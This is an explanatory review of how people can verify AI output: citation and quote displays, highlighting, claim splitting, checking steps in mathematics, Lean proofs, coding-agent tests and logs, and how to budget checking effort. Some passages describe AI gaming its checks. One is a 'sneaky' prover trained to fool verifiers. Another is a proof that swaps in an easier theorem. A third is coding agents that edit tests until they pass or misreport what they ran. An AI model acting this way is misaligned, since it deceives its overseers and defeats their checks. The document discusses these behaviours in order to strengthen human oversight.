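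According to an AI grader, people with the sidebar combined sources in their essays better than people with the folded list when the chatbot had shown more than about 22 citations, but worse when it had shown fewer. Neither experiment measured whether people noticed errors.

### Exact passages and quotes

A link to the exact passage saves the checker from searching the page. None of the experiments covered here compared such a link with one that opens the page at the top. The closest is the CSIRO experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), in which people judged entries faster from three paragraphs than from the full article, with no clear loss in errors caught. But the paragraphs were already on the screen, so people did not have to follow a link to reach them.

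A quote beside the claim also saves readers from having to open the link. In the Google DeepMind study, new raters given search results with quotes were slower and more accurate overall than raters who did their own research, but they caught about as many of the AI's mistakes. The case for quotes in a chatbot is that people who would never open a link might read two lines of text. Testing that would require comparing quotes with links rather than with raters' own research.

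### Highlighted matches

Highlighting is meant to save reading time by showing which words in the source correspond to the AI's answer. *HoT* (2025) tested a version in which the AI repeats the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlights the places where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with a limit of two minutes each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. The hourly figures below are calculated from the published averages:

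| | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62 | 72% | 21% | 21 |
| Highlights | 47 | 55% | 16% | 21 |

Highlights made people faster but didn't help them catch more errors per hour. For a batch of 100 answers, half of them wrong, people with highlights would finish in 79 minutes and miss 23 errors, while people without them would take 104 minutes and miss 14. Highlights made people more willing to accept an answer and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, compared with 1.4 without highlights. The size of this drop is uncertain because scores varied widely between students.

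*HoT* defends highlights by arguing that AI answers are usually right, so a gain on correct answers matters more than a loss on wrong ones. On these figures, highlights raise average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. But above 78%, accepting every answer unread is more accurate than checking with highlights.

People probably missed the errors because highlights show which facts the AI used, but the mistake is often in how it used them. For example, the AI can copy both numbers correctly from a question and then add them when it should subtract. Highlighted matches between a claim and a web page could mislead in the same way, because a page that denies the claim may use most of the same words. That is a guess, since *HoT* did not test web pages.

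### Single claims, warnings and uncertainty

When an answer is split into single claims, the checker doesn't have to work out what needs checking. The sentence about Neptune would become one claim about spacecraft and another about moons, so a checker would not accept both on good evidence for the moons alone. Splitting also shows how much there is to check. At the CSIRO pace of 33 seconds per judgement, an answer with 20 claims takes 11 minutes.

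*VArify* (2026) describes a system for checking AI answers about food science that tries to limit this work by starting with an overview. Users see the retrieved evidence before the answer, and open individual relationships and literature excerpts only where something looks doubtful. The system's designers leave open whether having more to inspect reduces the effort of checking or just moves it elsewhere. The study of screen layouts by Xu and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because all its participants saw answers split into claims.

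Marks on unsupported claims show the checker where to look first. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that compares each entry in an AI-filled table with the source document and shows how closely the wording matches. Comparing wording is quick, but "found new moons" closely matches "found no new moons", while a correct paraphrase may match poorly. The description includes no measurement of how the marks affect checkers. Many unsupported claims are true, so even an accurate mark is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Checkers may also assume that unmarked claims have been verified.

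Uncertainty highlighting marks the words or claims the AI is least sure of. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, highlighting by confidence helped people catch errors. In another, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took extra time and did not reliably make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. The summary gives no figures for time or errors. Highlighting also doesn't mark errors the AI makes confidently, which were about half of all errors in the Google DeepMind study.

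### PaperTrail

PaperTrail combines several of these features for researchers who ask an AI about scientific papers. A language model splits each paper into claims in advance, and software links each claim to the passages with the most similar wording. When a user asks a question, the model answers it, splits the answer into claims and matches these to claims in the papers. Teal cards show the relevant claims that the answer includes, with their evidence, and red cards show those it omits. A bar shows the share of relevant claims included.

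Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 NASA researchers. Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface already had passage links, so clicking a sentence in the AI's answer showed the exact source text. In one task, participants edited a 300-word AI draft comparing four papers on Mars exploration. In the other, they edited a draft defending one of the papers against critics. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

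| Average | Passage links | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of edited text to AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.84 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.14 |

People trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail but did not make more changes to its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure, slow responses and a cluttered screen. More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Responses took about 90 seconds, which another participant called "excruciatingly slow". A third found the screen cluttered on a small laptop, with nested windows that showed only a line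 or two at a time.

Time pressure alone can't explain the result, because it applied to both interfaces, but it could have hurt PaperTrail more, since people had to learn an unfamiliar layout in the same 20 minutes. Waiting for answers could have used up six of those minutes, since participants sent about four questions per task, although questions chosen from a prepared list got instant answers. The researchers excluded some people because delays had kept them from engaging with the system, so results from the remaining 26 may understate the problem. The drop in usability supports the complaint about clutter, but people rated their workload almost the same with both interfaces.

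The experiment's design may explain at least as much. PaperTrail split and marked the AI's chat answers, but the edits that counted were to a separate, unmarked draft. Someone who doubted a sentence in the draft had to ask about it in the chat, study the cards and take the result back to the editor.

The measure of editing was also a poor guide to checking. It was

1 − (word changes between draft and final text) / (length of the longer text),

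with common words left out. If 200 words remain, correcting four wrong figures gives 0.98, while rephrasing 40 words for style gives 0.80. The careful checker would appear to rely on the AI more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the edits, and suggest that some people may have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to problems.

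It is also unclear whether lower trust is an improvement. A short answer about four papers has to leave out most of what they contain, so red cards would appear beside good answers too. Some cards would also be missing, because the method for splitting papers recovered only 62% of the reference claims in one test set and 88% in another. PaperTrail shows that displaying claims and omissions can make people warier, but it is still unknown whether this helps them catch errors.

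### A screen for checking one claim at a time

A screen based on this evidence would give each claim its own row, with the claim on the left and a word-for-word quote on the right. The sentence about Neptune would take two rows. Beside "Neptune has more than 13 moons", the checker would see a quote giving the number of moons, under the site's name and the page's title. Beside "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune", she might see a quote about Voyager 2's flyby that doesn't rule out visits by other spacecraft. She could open the surrounding passage or the full page, then mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled.

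The screen would hide any AI verdict or reasoning about the claim. If the software found no quote, the row would show that, without a red warning that might suggest the claim was false. All the quotes would load before she started, to avoid PaperTrail's delays.

Rows can't show what an answer leaves out, so a summary of many documents would need a second view, such as one of the layouts that Xu and colleagues tested. In that layout, the more strongly any sentence in a document matches the summary, the closer the document appears to it. The document's height shows which part of the summary it matches.

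| Part of the screen | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden AI verdict and reasoning | Tested | Google DeepMind's raters caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw both |
| Quote beside the claim | Tested, with mixed results | Quotes improved new raters' accuracy but not practised raters' |
| Surrounding passage | Partly tested | Three paragraphs were faster to check than a full article, but worked less well for lists |
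| No highlighted matches | Tested on other material | Students missed more wrong answers with highlights |
| Second view for omissions | Tested | It beat a plain list, mainly on questions about topics and relevance |
| One claim per row | Inference | PaperTrail tested claim splitting only together with other features |
| Site name and page title | Inference | The AI did not write these cues, so its misreading of a page can't distort them |
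| Neutral note when there is no quote | Inference | Many unsupported claims are true |
| "Unsettled" option | Inference | A single quote often can't confirm words such as "only" |
| Quotes loaded in advance | Inference | PaperTrail's users complained about waiting |

These parts might work less well together than separately, as PaperTrail's crowded screen suggests. To test this fairly, researchers would plant known errors in AI answers, then give some people this screen and others the same answers with ordinary links. They would record the time spent on every claim, including those people got wrong, and count both the errors people caught and the correct claims they rejected. They should also let people skip the evidence, because a screen that works only for people told to read everything would do little for those who never click.

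## Checking code, reasoning and proofs

A quote can support a claim only if someone has already written down the relevant fact. When an AI says it has fixed a bug, or that a bathroom floor covers 50 square feet, there is usually no page to cite. The checker needs other evidence, and a computer can sometimes do part of the checking.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What a person still has to read |
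|---|---|---|
| A test that runs the code | Whether the code gives the expected results in certain cases | The expected results, and which cases are missing |
| A log of an agent's actions | Which commands ran and what they returned, if separate software kept the log | The entries behind the claim |
| A worked derivation | Whether the answer follows from the question | Every step |
| A machine-checked proof | Whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement and its definitions |

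### Following a solution step by step

The bathroom problem comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of students checking an AI's answers to school mathematics problems. The floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Ten tiles make 60 inches, or 5 feet, and 20 make 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. A solution that wrongly converted 60 inches to 6 feet would look just as tidy but give an area of 60 square feet.

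The researchers showed the same kind of solution in four layouts: ordinary text, separate text steps, lines of simplified code, and a diagram linking each quantity to the ones calculated from it. The last three were interactive. They kept the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

Each of the 125 students used one layout to judge ten solutions. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. Students who rejected a solution also had to name the faulty step.

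| Layout | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with all three interactive layouts than with text, but not significantly faster with any of them. At these rates, students checking 100 wrong solutions would take about 97 minutes with the diagram and find the faulty step in 85 of them, compared with about 108 minutes and 66 solutions with text.

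The accuracy column can be misleading because a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. Each student checked only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about how often students reject correct work. Identifying the faulty step is a better measure because students can't do it just by being suspicious.

These results are much better than those for *HoT*'s highlights, perhaps because a diagram shows how the AI used the facts as well as which ones it used. But the interactive layouts changed several things at once, and the undergraduates could have solved these problems themselves. The AI that built the displays also worked from solutions with the faulty step already labeled, so it might not show its own unnoticed mistakes as clearly.

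### Training models to write checkable solutions

Better layout is of little use if readers can't follow the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family purely to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

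The researchers then tried training a "prover" to write solutions that a much smaller model, the "verifier", could check. They aimed to approximate two properties, since neither is fully achievable in practice. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including any that a model similar to the prover writes to fool it.

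In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then practised two roles, a helpful one that wrote correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that wrote convincing wrong ones. Its reward was

*R* = *sV* if *V* > 0, and −1 otherwise,

where *V* is the verifier's score for a solution, relative to the average for that problem and role. The sign *s* is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The next verifier trained on these solutions too, so it learned from the ones that had fooled its predecessor.

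Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. But they were correct less often than solutions from the model trained only on answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for the contractors to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The 45-second limit was also tight, since students in Zhou and colleagues' study took about a minute on problems from the same collection.

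*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and trains another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. This made solutions easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves it to future work to measure the benefit to human checkers.

An earlier method, Self-Proving Models, trains a model to pass a fixed verification procedure that queries it about each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that such ideas are hard to apply to people, because the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly and a person can get even a prescribed check wrong. Mathematicians increasingly use software for such checks.

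### A counterexample that is hard to find and easy to check

Some mathematical claims need very little checking. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length, using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

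In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. It takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, to three others:

*A* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*B* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*C* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader can confirm the shared output by substitution. At the second point, for instance, *C* is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero. The remaining step is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

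In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). People can check the map without knowing how Fable found it, which illustrates Fok and Weld's point about explanations that let people verify an answer.

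### What Lean settles

Most proofs are long arguments that no single calculation can confirm. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Writing proofs this way used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines in older systems. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

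People can confirm that the proof is valid without reading those lines, but someone has to run the check. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, describes how the blog author's computer ran out of memory during the check. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded.

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so the statement is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero.

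People would at least notice that mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by two. If "every number" were mistakenly written as "some number", the pair 3 and 5 would prove the statement, and Lean would accept the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formal statements of mathematical problems, lists such mix-ups, missing assumptions and subtraction that stops at zero among the common errors.

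The Lean code may also prove a different result from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does.

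### How much of a formal proof a person must read

How much people have to check now depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. For a famous theorem, they may have almost nothing to check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* notes that Mathlib, Lean's main library, already includes a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked. If a theorem is not in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

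Checking the definitions behind a formally proved statement can take a lot of reading. Axiom, an AI company, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Only about 5,600 of those lines (about 2%) contain the definitions that matter, but Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

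AI can help a reviewer find the parts that need reading. *MechAlign* (2026) describes LeanTrace, a tool that picks out the definitions a statement depends on, which could show a reviewer where to look. *MechAlign* used it to search 201 theorems from OpenAI's release for mismatches between the Lean code and the descriptions in its comments. Nobody had independently checked those descriptions against the papers, and if a comment misdescribes a theorem in the same way as the code, this method will miss the error. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) includes a prompt that asks an AI to answer only "aligned" or "misaligned". A person who accepts that answer is again using the AI as an oracle.

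Checking is also easier when the formal statement is kept separate from the proof. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers compared each formal statement with its mathematical source, without having to follow how the AI had built the proof. The formal statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) were written by hand over ten months, and every one was reviewed. This work occasionally revealed an error in the published statement, usually a missing assumption.

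The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter safeguard for proofs that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-written ones. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. A program called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written checkers, in case one has a bug. This prevents an AI from substituting an easier theorem for the intended one, but it won't catch a mistake in the trusted file.

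### Tests and logs from coding agents

Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run software, offer tests more often than proofs. A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the expected one. Choosing the expected result is much like writing the formal statement to be proved, because a mistake in either can let incorrect code pass the check.

Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders over $100, but the coding agent reads this as $100 or more. If the agent also writes the test, the test will require free delivery on an order of exactly $100, and the faulty code will pass. A reviewer could catch the mistake by comparing that line of the test with the shop's request, but would find it harder to notice that no test covers, say, refunded orders.

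Let *d* be the share of an agent's changes that are wrong and *a* the chance that a wrong change passes the tests. If correct changes always pass, the share of passing changes that are wrong is

*da* / (*da* + 1 − *d*).

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but completed the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check, so 56% of its submissions were wrong (*d* = 56%). If such an agent keeps changing the code or the tests until everything passes, all its wrong changes pass (*a* = 1), and 56% of the passing changes are still wrong. If independent tests let through only a fifth of the wrong changes, about 20% of the passing changes would be wrong.

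It therefore makes sense for someone other than the agent to write the important tests before it starts, and to stop the agent from editing them. Software can confirm that the tests ran on the final version of the code, but a person still has to judge whether they would expose the errors that matter. In large organisations, Jarmak notes, the full set of tests may be too slow to run on every change, so a reviewer also needs to know which tests the agent skipped.

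Tests tend to catch the defects that cause visible failures, so reviewers have to find the subtler ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found in their programming experiment that people often miss these. It is much less clear how many reviewers catch per hour. Measuring this would require timing reviewers on a mix of sound changes and changes with defects that the agent's own tests don't catch.

An agent's statement that it ran the tests is a claim to check. Jarmak treats an agent's report as a sign that work is ready for inspection, not as proof that it is finished. A log kept by separate software is better evidence because it records the commands and their output regardless of what the agent later reports. The reviewer can find the test run in the log, then look for later edits to the code or the tests.

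Logs can have gaps too. If an agent sends a payment and crashes before recording the result, the log shows the attempt but not whether the money went through. The reviewer has to look at the bank account before she lets the agent try again.

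## Deciding which claims deserve human time

Checking the bank account before an agent retries a payment takes a reviewer a minute and can prevent a double payment, but the same minute would be wasted on a misspelt code comment. Most claims fall between these two, and reviewers can decide which to check by comparing the time a check takes with the expected loss from skipping it.

### When one check pays

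Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *d* the checker's error detection rate and *f* her false rejection rate. An accepted error costs *L*, a rejected truth costs *M*, and the check itself costs *c*. Someone who accepts the claim unread loses *pL* on average. Someone who checks it loses

*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fM* + *c*,

because she still misses some errors, rejects some true claims and uses up time. Checking is the cheaper choice when

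*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fM* + *c*,

or, solving for *p*, when the error probability is above

*p*\* = (*c* + *fM*) / (*dL* + *fM*).

Suppose an accepted error costs $20 and a rejected truth costs $1, about the price of a minute's second look at $60 an hour. With the detection and false rejection rates estimated earlier from the CSIRO averages, the thresholds are:

| Aid | Cost of a check | Errors detected | True claims rejected | Checking pays above |
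|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three passages | $0.55 | 81% | 16% | 4.3% |
| AI explanation | $0.42 | 40% | 2% | 5.5% |
| Full article | $0.76 | 74% | 9% | 5.7% |

Checking a claim with passages is worth the time once the claim has more than about a 1 in 23 chance of being wrong. The threshold is higher for the explanation, even though it is the quickest aid, because people who used it missed more than half of the errors. The threshold is highest for the article, mainly because reading it takes longest.

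Cheaper labour changes the order. The participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* earned $12 an hour, and at that wage the thresholds drop to 1.7% with passages, 1.3% with explanations and 1.6% with the article. Changing the two losses, with labour back at $60 an hour, gives:

| Accepted error | Rejected truth | Passages | Explanation | Full article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
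| $200 | $1 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| $20 | $5 | 7.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| $20 | $20 | 19.3% | 9.8% | 15.4% |

Raising *L* lowers all three thresholds in about the same proportion, so it barely affects their order. Raising *M* makes an aid less worthwhile if it leads people to reject true claims. When rejecting a true claim costs more than about $2.70, the explanation has the lowest threshold.

The lowest threshold is only the point where checking starts to save money. Above it, the best aid is the one with the largest net saving, *pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* − *c*. When both kinds of mistake cost $20, the best aid is the explanation for claims with an error probability between about 10% and 21%, the article between 21% and 42%, and passages above 42%.

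The thresholds may be too low for an AI that makes few errors, because 30% of the CSIRO entries were wrong and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If the detection rate with passages halved, the first threshold would rise from 4.3% to 8.6%.

### All, none or a sample

Factories face a similar decision about parts from suppliers. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule: under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none. The break-even defect rate is the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. This is the threshold above with a perfect inspector, since setting *d* to 1 and *f* to 0 leaves *c*/*L*. For the passages, that threshold would be 2.75%, and the checkers' mistakes raise it to 4.3%.

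The rule is all or none because identical items have the same odds of a defect, so if one is worth checking, they all are. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), Deming therefore called acceptance sampling (judging a shipment by testing part of it) a waste of money. Lean manufacturers, according to the blog, skip inspection for suppliers they trust and inspect everything from new or doubtful ones until quality improves.

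The same AI can write a careful report and a careless one on the same day, and checking a sample of claims can help show which kind a report is. Suppose a report of 200 claims is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 15%. Checking every claim with passages saves about $120 per report on average. Checking 20 claims first, and continuing only if they include a confirmed error, saves about $150. With this approach, the checker stops early on 85% of the reports with a 1% error rate and 7% of those with a 15% error rate.

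### Two hours for 200 claims

The limit is often time rather than money. With three relevant paragraphs ready for every claim, a person working at the CSIRO pace could check all 200 in 110 minutes. Claims that need web research take longer. Google DeepMind's raters completed 14.8 ratings an hour with quotes, and at that speed a person could check about 30 claims in two hours.

Suppose the report is about a medical treatment and contains four kinds of claim:

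| Kind of claim | Number | Chance of error | Loss from an accepted error | Expected loss per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 30 | 2% | $200 | $4.00 |
| Findings combined from several studies | 30 | 15% | $50 | $7.50 |
| Historical background | 30 | 30% | $5 | $1.50 |
| Everything else | 110 | 3% | $20 | $0.60 |

If the checker catches 80% of the errors she looks at, her choice of 30 claims makes a large difference:

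| How she chooses | Errors caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.1 | $55 |
| Highest stakes (doses) | 0.5 | $96 |
| Highest chance of error | 7.2 | $36 |
| Highest expected loss (combined findings) | 3.6 | $180 |

Checking the claims most likely to be wrong catches the most errors but prevents the least harm, less even than checking claims at random. Checking the claims with the highest stakes does better, although she would most likely spend two hours on the doses and find nothing wrong. Only checking the combined findings prevents harm worth more than the $120 that her time costs. The threshold for a single claim leads to the same choice, because at $4 a check only the combined findings are worth checking.

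All of this assumes every check takes four minutes. Combined findings probably take longer, since checking them means reading more than one passage. If each took 12 minutes, she could check only ten and would prevent $60 of losses, so she should start with the doses. She should rank claims by net saving per minute, much as the diet model in foraging theory ranks sources by value per minute of use.

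A person checking AI claims can usually judge the stakes by reading a claim, but the chance of error is harder to guess. The AI's confidence and her record of errors in similar claims both give some indication. If she relies on either alone, she may never check a kind of claim that the AI confidently gets wrong.

### Measuring what the checks miss

A random audit covers that gap. The overseer picks unchecked claims at random and has someone examine them thoroughly. Auditing one report gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two errors in 20 audited claims suggest a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Pooling audits from many reports narrows the interval. If 300 audited claims contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, although auditing that many takes 20 hours at four minutes each.

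The auditor makes mistakes too. If she rejects a share *r* of the audited claims, then

*r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and so *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If 5% of the claims were wrong and the CSIRO rates for passages applied, she would reject about 19% of the claims, and four in five of those rejections would be false alarms. Anyone who treated the 19% as the AI's error rate would overestimate it nearly fourfold. Checking each rejected claim again removes most of the false alarms but does not catch the errors she accepted.

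Seeded errors help estimate how many mistakes a checker misses. Someone plants known errors among the claims, keeps a list, and removes them after the check. If the checker rejects 35 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 70%. If she also finds 21 real errors, the batch probably held about 30, so she missed about nine. The margin is wide, since 35 out of 50 is compatible with a detection rate from 55% to 82%, which puts the total number of real errors between 26 and 38.

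The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. If a planted error changes a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, a careful reader can catch it by checking one sentence, but an AI's own mistake may be a correct figure attributed to the wrong group of patients. Omissions take more work to plant because they require deleting something true. Past errors that checkers missed at first are probably the best ones to copy.

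Random audits show how often the AI is wrong and whether the person is checking the right claims, while seeded errors show only how well she checks. Random audits are also better when developers train an AI on the results of checks, because if a fixed rule determined which claims to check, training would not discourage errors in the others.

### Filtering candidates for experts

In the cases so far, wrongly rejecting a true claim does little harm, but in research it can mean missing a discovery. An AI may produce hundreds of attempts at an open problem, with perhaps one correct proof among them, and experts have time to read only some. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a second AI filter the attempts first. They want the filter to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting less than a fixed share of the correct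 ones, such as 5%.

If a share *v* of the candidates is valid, and the filter has an error detection rate *H* and a false rejection rate *F*, the number of candidates an expert reads for each valid one that survives is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *H*) / (*v*(1 − *F*)).

With one valid solution in 100 and *F* at 5%, a filter that rejects half of the invalid solutions leaves the expert 53 to read, while one that rejects 90% leaves about 11.

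Their system, OSVerify, filters solutions in two steps. It first divides a solution into halves, quarters and smaller pieces, and looks for possible errors in each piece and in the whole. It then takes each suspected error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The filter rejects a solution if at least one suspected error appears that serious. Judging a specific error was much easier for the model than judging a whole solution. On one set of research problems, the standard measure of how well it separated right from wrong rose from 0.68 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

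The usual alternative is to have the AI judge the whole solution many times and count the votes. Compared with voting, at the same low false rejection rates, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions left for human review by 46% on average, and by 57% after the researchers trained the second step. These are the results for one model, gpt-oss-120b, with the false rejection rate held to 5%. The expert's reading is calculated for one valid solution in 100:

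| Filter | Competition problems: invalid solutions rejected | Expert's reading per valid solution | Research problems: invalid solutions rejected | Expert's reading per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 65 | 36% | 68 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 32 | 58% | 45 |
| OSVerify, trained | 90% | 12 | 62% | 40 |

The gain is smaller on the research problems, which are closer to the intended use. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models on problems with known answers. They counted solutions rather than the time experts spent, and the solutions that get past a good filter may well take the longest to refute. They also used the known answers to set the rejection threshold, and left open how to set it reliably for a new kind of problem. Outside such tests, the system found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and it helped an AI problem solver settle three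 open conjectures whose proofs experts have since confirmed.

An expert could also do the second step herself. If she is told where the suspected error is, she could confirm or dismiss it without reading the whole proof. Nobody has yet measured how long this takes.

### When checking limits discovery

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that generates candidates, verifies them, stores the accepted ones and retrains on them. Suppose each candidate costs *g* to generate and *t* to verify, and the budget is *B*. The system can then process *B*/(*g* + *t*) candidates. If each has a chance *m* of being both valid and new, and the verifier accepts a valid one with probability *r*, the expected number of discoveries is about

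*Brm* / (*g* + *t*).

When verification is much more expensive than generation, the generation cost *g* hardly affects how many candidates the system can check. If each candidate costs 10 cents to generate and $10 to check, a budget of $1,010 covers 100 candidates. Free generation would raise that to 101, while halving the price of a check would raise it to 198.

The model also shows how accurate the checks have to be. Let *U* be the chance that a candidate is invalid, and suppose that at most a share *φ* of the newly accepted results may be invalid. The verifier can then accept no more than a share

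*rmφ* / (*U*(1 − *φ*))

of the invalid candidates. If half of the candidates are invalid, *r* is 90% and *φ* is 10%, this limit is 2% while one candidate in ten is a new discovery. Once the easy discoveries run out and only one in 100 is new, it drops to 0.2%. A verifier as accurate as the CSIRO participants with passages would be hopeless at that point, because about 92% of the additions to the store would be invalid. The retrained system could then learn from those mistakes and produce more like them.

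Both results are calculated from a simplified model that leaves out correlated errors and delays in checking, but they suggest where scarce experts are most useful. Avestimehr and colleagues propose a design principle that experts should suggest candidates while the AI can reach many discoveries and redirect the search when it can reach few. Where no formal checker exists, experts should spend their time verifying.

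### An economy short of checkers

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They give each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result is

*wT* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *T* is the time the truth takes to emerge, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience, which lets her judge the outcome sooner. *T* is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for an investment in a new company. A firm automates a task when the AI is cheaper than a worker, and verifies the result when that costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety.

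| | Cheap enough to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap enough to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Too expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

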